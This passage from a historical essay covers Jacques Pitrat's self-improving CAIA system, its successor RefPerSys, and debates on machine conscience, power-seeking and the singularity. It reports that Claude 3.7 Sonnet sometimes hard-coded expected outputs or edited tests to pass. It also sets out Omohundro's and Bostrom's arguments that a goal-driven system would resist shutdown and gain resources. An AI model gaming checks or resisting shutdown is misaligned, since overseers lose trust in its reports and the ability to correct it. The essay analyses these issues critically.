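In February 2016 Pitrat gave CAIA's code to Basile Starynkevitch, the software engineer who had earlier examined MACISTE. Starynkevitch (2020), in *From CAIA to RefPerSys*, counted 506,558 lines. Nearly all were in C, and CAIA had generated all of the C. By 2018 CAIA had 14,000 rules, and according to Pitrat it had created a large part of them itself.

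Yseop's *Seminar with Jacques Pitrat the father of symbolic AI*, a software company's report of a late talk in Paris, gives a lower figure. According to the report, CAIA could then solve 230 families of problems and had programmed about 15% of its own modules.

The claims that CAIA generated all its C code and that it programmed 15% of its modules are compatible, because CAIA could compile rules into C that a person may have written. The half-million lines of C are therefore a poor measure of how far the bootstrap had come. Starynkevitch ran a standard cost estimate on them and got 138 person-years of development, but such formulas assume that people wrote the code by hand. The 15% is a better measure of the bootstrap, and it is a modest result for more than thirty years of work.

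### Pitrat as judge of his own system

Pitrat built CAIA, chose its problems, changed it between lives and judged whether each change was an improvement. He also compared its results with those of others. The 2008 report compares the results of one life with those of human AI scientists, and according to Yseop's account of the seminar, CAIA usually did better than algorithms written for a particular problem. Someone else would have to run tests to settle either point.

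In the AfIA essay, Pitrat argued that CAIA's progress should be judged by how much less human knowledge it needed, rather than by better scores. When CAIA replaced a module he had written with one it had made, he counted that as a gain even if the results were no better, though in his experience they often were. The final aim was to have no human knowledge left in the system. But he accepted that only a system's author would really notice this kind of progress, because reviewers could not see it in the performance and could hardly find it by reading thousands of rules they had not written. He concluded that nobody can properly judge a bootstrap until it is finished.

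The shrinking human share is a sensible measure of Pitrat's aim, but it is hard to apply. Modules differ in size and difficulty, so a percentage may mean very little. If Pitrat wrote the module that creates another module, his knowledge is still in the system, one level up. A count of modules also leaves out the work of stating the problem, which he thought was sometimes 99% of a researcher's job. One of his collaborators, Carmen Lopez Laiseca, wrote a system that translated problems from French into ALICE's language, but CAIA received its problems already formalised.

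Pitrat knew how easily formalising a problem could go wrong, and joked that the task required too much intelligence to be left to people. Quinqueton repeats a riddle from Pitrat's blog in which one mathematician learns the product of two whole numbers between 2 and 100, another learns their sum, and each works out the numbers from what the other can or cannot deduce. If the mathematicians don't know about the upper limit of 100, the riddle has a second solution, even though both numbers in it are below 100.

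Pitrat's conclusion that judgement must wait until the end goes too far, because a partial bootstrap can pass or fail a test whatever happens later. Somebody could run one version of CAIA for a month, then compare the methods it had made with those it started with, on problems chosen by a third party. The test on 512 problems already comes close to this.

Other people could examine some of Pitrat's work for themselves. In 2009 he put a version of MALICE on his website, where users could download it and watch all three modes at work on problems it had learned to solve. Starynkevitch published the 2016 code of CAIA with instructions for building it; the build takes about 15 minutes of processor time. He found an error in one of the generated files and called the program's memory handling a design mistake. He also found that CAIA used about 80% of its C compiler's optimisation passes, and estimated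 that without them it would lose perhaps 30% of its performance. Pitrat had believed that CAIA depended little on the compiler because it used only a small part of the C language.

Outsiders could confirm that the programs existed and ran. The bootstrap was harder to judge, because Pitrat kept most of the history of who contributed what, over more than a thousand versions, in his head. He made a similar point about other people's systems in *Artificial Beings*. He took most of the book's examples from CAIA because he thought only a system's author could describe it accurately. He admired Lenat's EURISKO, for example, but could not examine its programs in detail or experiment with it.

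### RefPerSys

Starynkevitch and other volunteers started a new system, RefPerSys (Reflexive Persistent System), rather than continuing from CAIA's code. According to Baron and Grandbastien, the group hoped to apply it to fields beyond constraint problems, such as health. RefPerSys is free software written in C++, and it saves its state when it stops and reloads it when it restarts. The group plans to bootstrap it as Pitrat did CAIA, one small feature at a time.

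By March 2020 the basic data structures of RefPerSys had been designed, but rules, and meta-rules compiled into code, were still on Starynkevitch's list of future work. According to a December 2021 notice (RefPerSys, 2021), the project had about 23,000 lines of code and no funding, and its developers worked on it in their spare time. *Welcome to the RefPerSys stand!*, from the 2022 FOSDEM free-software conference, still presents it as work in progress that "should become" a declarative programming language. On the project's code page, the developers describe their design draft as very incomplete and ask readers to tell them about any funding opportunities.

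## Consciousness, conscience and machines more intelligent than people

Pitrat wanted to build an efficient machine rather than a conscious one. He looked for anything in CAIA that resembled human consciousness or conscience only after it began to give satisfactory results. He found some of each, and argued in *Artificial Beings* that CAIA could not have done its work without them. In his view, a system needs consciousness to learn and adapt to new situations, and a conscience to be autonomous.

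### Observing and judging

The French word *conscience* covers the meanings of four English words (awakeness, awareness, consciousness and conscience), as Gérard Sabah points out in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat* (2022). Sabah worked on language processing and designed his own model of machine consciousness in the 1990s.

Pitrat used "consciousness" to mean the ability to observe one's own knowledge and workings. He distinguished six aspects of it, including knowing what one is doing, knowing what one knows and having a model of oneself. CAIA had much of this ability because it kept a stack of the function calls in progress. It could stop at any step, find out which module was running and why, and then resume where it left off.

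No system can observe everything it does, because it would also have to observe itself observing, and so on without end. Pitrat's solution, which he describes in the AfIA essay, was to let the system run at full speed and switch to a slower mode to examine what it was doing only when something met the criteria it had set. People can't choose what to examine in this way, since most of what happens in their brains never becomes conscious.

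CAIA learned from these observations. Its analysis of why MALICE had missed better solutions led to the method that made fewer guesses than Pitrat's.

Conscience, in Pitrat's sense, is the ability to judge what one has done or might do. When CAIA invented a problem, it decided whether the problem was interesting enough to keep. It also ranked its waiting tasks and began with the most important and the easiest. A program without such judgements could not run for a month by itself, because somebody would have to keep telling it what to do next.

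Pitrat added that an autonomous agent must not be completely predictable. This rules out a traffic light, which works alone for years but which nobody would call autonomous. CAIA followed a program, so it was predictable in theory, but its decisions depended on so many earlier events that nobody could have worked them out in advance. Unpredictability is weak evidence of autonomy, though, since dice are unpredictable too. CAIA's ranking of its own tasks is better evidence.

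These definitions all describe what a system does and leave open whether it feels anything. Pitrat wrote that he had never understood how one could represent qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as redness, and he did not see how a program could use the concept. He also warned readers that when he wrote that a machine "thinks", he meant only that it processes data to produce new data, which help determine what it does next. Sabah reduces Pitrat's notion of consciousness further, to the efficient management in memory of representations of oneself, others and the world.

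Starynkevitch's review of the book, *Artificial Ethics*, appeared on the technology site Slashdot in May 2009 (under a wrong title taken from an online shop). One reader replied that the main difference between people and machines might be the ability to feel. Pitrat offered no answer to this. "Self-monitoring" would have been a safer name for what CAIA had, although his definition has the advantage that anyone with access to the program can check whether it applies.

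### From good results to moral rules

What Pitrat called CAIA's conscience mostly sorted good results from poor ones and worthwhile tasks from useless ones, which made CAIA better at its research. Most of it had nothing to do with morality in the usual sense, but the last chapters of the book discuss laws for artificial beings, the implementation of moral laws, and a system that changes its own conscience.

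The philosopher John Sullins describes this part in a 2010 review of *Artificial Beings*. Pitrat began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In order of priority, they require a robot not to harm people, to obey orders and to protect itself. Pitrat thought them too rigid. Since nobody can write a complete set of rules in advance, he proposed giving the machine limited guidelines and letting it learn and edit its own rules of behaviour.

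He expected the result to be quite unlike a human conscience. Evolution gave people pressing concerns, such as survival, reproduction and hoarding scarce goods, which often conflict with acting morally. Machines would be free of these concerns and could consider courses of action too alien for people to contemplate. Sullins presents this as an opportunity, but it could equally be a danger, because no person might accept what the machines propose.

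Sabah came to nearly the opposite conclusion about editing the rules. Nobody can foresee everything that an increasingly autonomous program will do, so he wanted a robust module to monitor the rest of the system. This module would have untouchable values and general principles that delay or forbid dangerous operations, such as permanently deleting a component that took a lot of work to create and has long proved effective. Human values change and depend on culture, he wrote, but those of machines are fixed, and it is highly desirable that they stay fixed and out of the system's reach.

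Yet Sabah also observes that Asimov kept finding situations in which his laws failed, which suggests that no fixed set of laws can anticipate every circumstance. The same difficulty led Pitrat to editable rules. In slides with the same title as his article, Sabah (2020) mentions the need for robust supervision, then writes "validation and control" followed by a question mark.

Pitrat's proposal has a problem that Sabah's avoids. A system that edits its own rules has to judge each change by the rules it already has. If these are slightly wrong, it may approve changes that make them worse. In CAIA a bad rule could at most waste a few weeks of computer time, and Pitrat could remove it before the next run. With a system that acted in the world, one would at least want to prevent it from changing its values and let it revise only the principles for applying them, though someone would still have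 to get the values right at the start.

### What machines could do that people cannot

In the AfIA essay, Pitrat lists abilities that machines could have and that people wholly or partly lack. He leaves out speed and memory size because everyone was already using them.

Pitrat valued self-observation highly because it would allow a system to "meta-explain", or give its reasons for trying a step as well as the reasons the step is valid. For example, one proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers multiplies together all the whole numbers from 1 to n, for any n greater than 1, and adds 1. No number from 2 to n divides the result, so its prime factors are all larger than n. A reader can easily check this proof without learning why anyone would think of that product. Even the person who finds a proof often can't supply such an explanation, and Pitrat said that he had suffered from the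 lack of them when he was taught mathematics.

Knowing its own methods also lets a system search among them instead of among possible answers. In CAIA each method had conditions that triggered it, conditions that ruled it out and a priority. Sabah gives the example of finding all positive whole numbers m and n below 10<sup>18</sup> such that

4m + 3n² = 817,401,078,957,542,034

A program could try every n whose square is small enough, about 522 million cases. CAIA reasoned that 3n² must be even, because the total and 4m are both even. So n is even, n² is a multiple of 4, and the left side is a multiple of 4. The number on the right is not, so there is no solution. The argument takes a few lines and holds for all whole numbers, including negative ones, for which trying cases would never end.

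Another advantage of AI systems is that they can be copied. Psychologists value identical twins because they can compare them, and an AI system can have any number of twins. It can put them in different situations, or change one detail in each, and compare the results. It can also take risks, because a copy remains if an experiment destroys the original. Pitrat thought that people are sometimes right to avoid risk but miss useful experiments by doing so, like a chess player who never becomes very good because they never want to lose.

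Machines can also change themselves quickly. Pitrat knew that the English drive on the left, but he needed several days in England before he remembered it at every crossing, and almost as long to readjust when he got home. A program only has to swap "left" and "right". It can replace any of its modules, even the one that replaces modules, and use the new version immediately, though Pitrat advised making a backup first.

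None of this amounts to intelligence by itself. An ordinary debugging tool can inspect every step of a program without learning anything from it. Even CAIA, which could locate its own bugs, relied on Pitrat to correct them.

### Would such machines seek power?

Pitrat thought people should not fixate on the possibility of AI systems taking power. That fear rests on the debatable assumption that their intelligence will be like ours. Evolution favoured domineering and aggressive beings, and he asked why we would give our AI systems such behaviour. He did think we would have to get used to living with beings more intelligent than ourselves.

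This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to want power for its own sake, but the main argument for worrying about AI and power does not depend on temperament. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't play while off, and a reason to acquire more computers, because they would improve its play. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that almost any final goal gives a capable system the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping its final goal unchanged and gaining resources. Bostrom agrees with Pitrat that an artificial mind may be nothing like a human one, but he doesn't think this makes it safe.

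Copying does not remove the problem either. Sabah notes that machines can take great risks because survival is not their essential value. In Omohundro's argument, though, survival matters only as a means to a system's goal. A system with a hundred copies has little reason to protect any one of them, but it still has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting down all hundred.

The argument has limits, because a reason to gain power leads to action only if the system recognises it, has the means to act on it and expects the gain to be worth the effort. CAIA would have benefited from a faster computer, but it had no way to get one and no knowledge that this was possible. A system with a small task and a deadline may have nothing to gain from power. Pitrat could have answered Omohundro by recommending that people build only such systems, but he wanted a general system that chose its own tasks,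 could rewrite any part of itself and would eventually need no human help. That system would meet Omohundro's conditions much better than CAIA did.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) that the model sometimes cheated on tests of the code it was writing. It wrote code that returned the values the tests expected without solving the general problem, or it changed the tests to match its code. This is a long way from seizing power, and the model may only have been taking the easiest way to pass. Still, a system can get around people's checks even if nobody gave it a domineering character, so leaving that character out is not enough.

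### Pitrat's singularity and three others

The final goal of Pitrat's bootstrap was what he called the singularity, the point at which AI would develop by itself. Porcheron quotes a 1995 article in which Pitrat expected progress to be slow at first, with each advance speeding up the next. In 2018 he wrote that it would be irresponsible to refuse the effort merely because the task was so complex.

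The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, described a similar process in 1965. A machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the French version that Porcheron quotes, the machine only has to obey. The original wording is closer to Pitrat's view, since Good also counted on the machine to help with something that people might not manage alone. But Good treated docility as a condition that might fail, whereas Pitrat saw little reason to expect trouble.

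Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed a much stricter form of self-improvement in 2003. His Gödel machine starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware and its goal, and spends part of its time searching for proofs. It rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change will serve its goal better than continuing to search would. This protects it from changes that only look promising, as long as the description is correct. But it must also reject every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, which for complicated programs is likely to be most of them. Pitrat's approach was to try a change, see what happened and keep a backup, which allows far more changes, including bad ones.

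Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, came closest to Pitrat's plan around 2000 with the idea of a seed AI, a program built to understand and improve its own design. It has to be just good enough at the start to begin that process. Yudkowsky soon concluded that designers must get the system's goals right before it becomes powerful, because later versions will tend to preserve whatever goals they inherit, but Pitrat was content to let the system revise its own rules of conduct.

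### The forecast of 2018

The AfIA bulletin had asked its contributors how their fields would develop over ten years. Pitrat replied with "a perspective at 100 years", because he did not expect an explosion of strong AI within the next ten. He did not think he could foresee the details of AI's future any better than he had foreseen that of computers. When he first encountered computers in 1958, he and his colleagues thought they would be useful for solving differential equations and preparing payrolls, and nobody imagined what they would become.

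The ten years run until April 2028. Well before then, AI had begun to take over some of the work of programmers and AI researchers:

- Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.
- The evaluation organisation METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), measured tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. The length that AI agents could complete half of the time had doubled about every seven months for six years.
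- Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had made a key calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

Pitrat's forecast may still prove correct. Sabah describes the aim of strong AI as performing at least as well as people in every domain where intelligence is useful, and none of these examples shows a system that general. But a hundred years now looks far too long, and AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is a small example of what Pitrat predicted in 1995, that progress in AI would speed up further progress.

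Pitrat was wrong about how AI would become able to help with AI research. The systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and none grew out of a hand-written set of rules like CAIA's. Pitrat had feared that the successes of specialised AI would draw effort away from strong AI. Instead, some of the methods behind those successes led to systems general enough to help with AI research.

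People still direct that research. They chose the problems that AlphaEvolve worked on. The project that most resembles CAIA is The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. It proposes ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. Pitrat had joked that CAIA did not publish scientific papers yet. The AI Scientist produced three for a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one of them scored above the average acceptance threshold. Nobody edited the papers, but people picked out the most promising results at each stage.

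The AI Scientist also has something like a conscience in Pitrat's sense, since an automated reviewer judges its papers. On conference submissions from 2025, the reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones) was 66%, about the same as human reviewers'. Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to compare papers the system had written with different language models, and found that newer models produced better papers. Those models came from outside the system, so The AI Scientist was not building its own successor, which is what Pitrat wanted CAIA to do.
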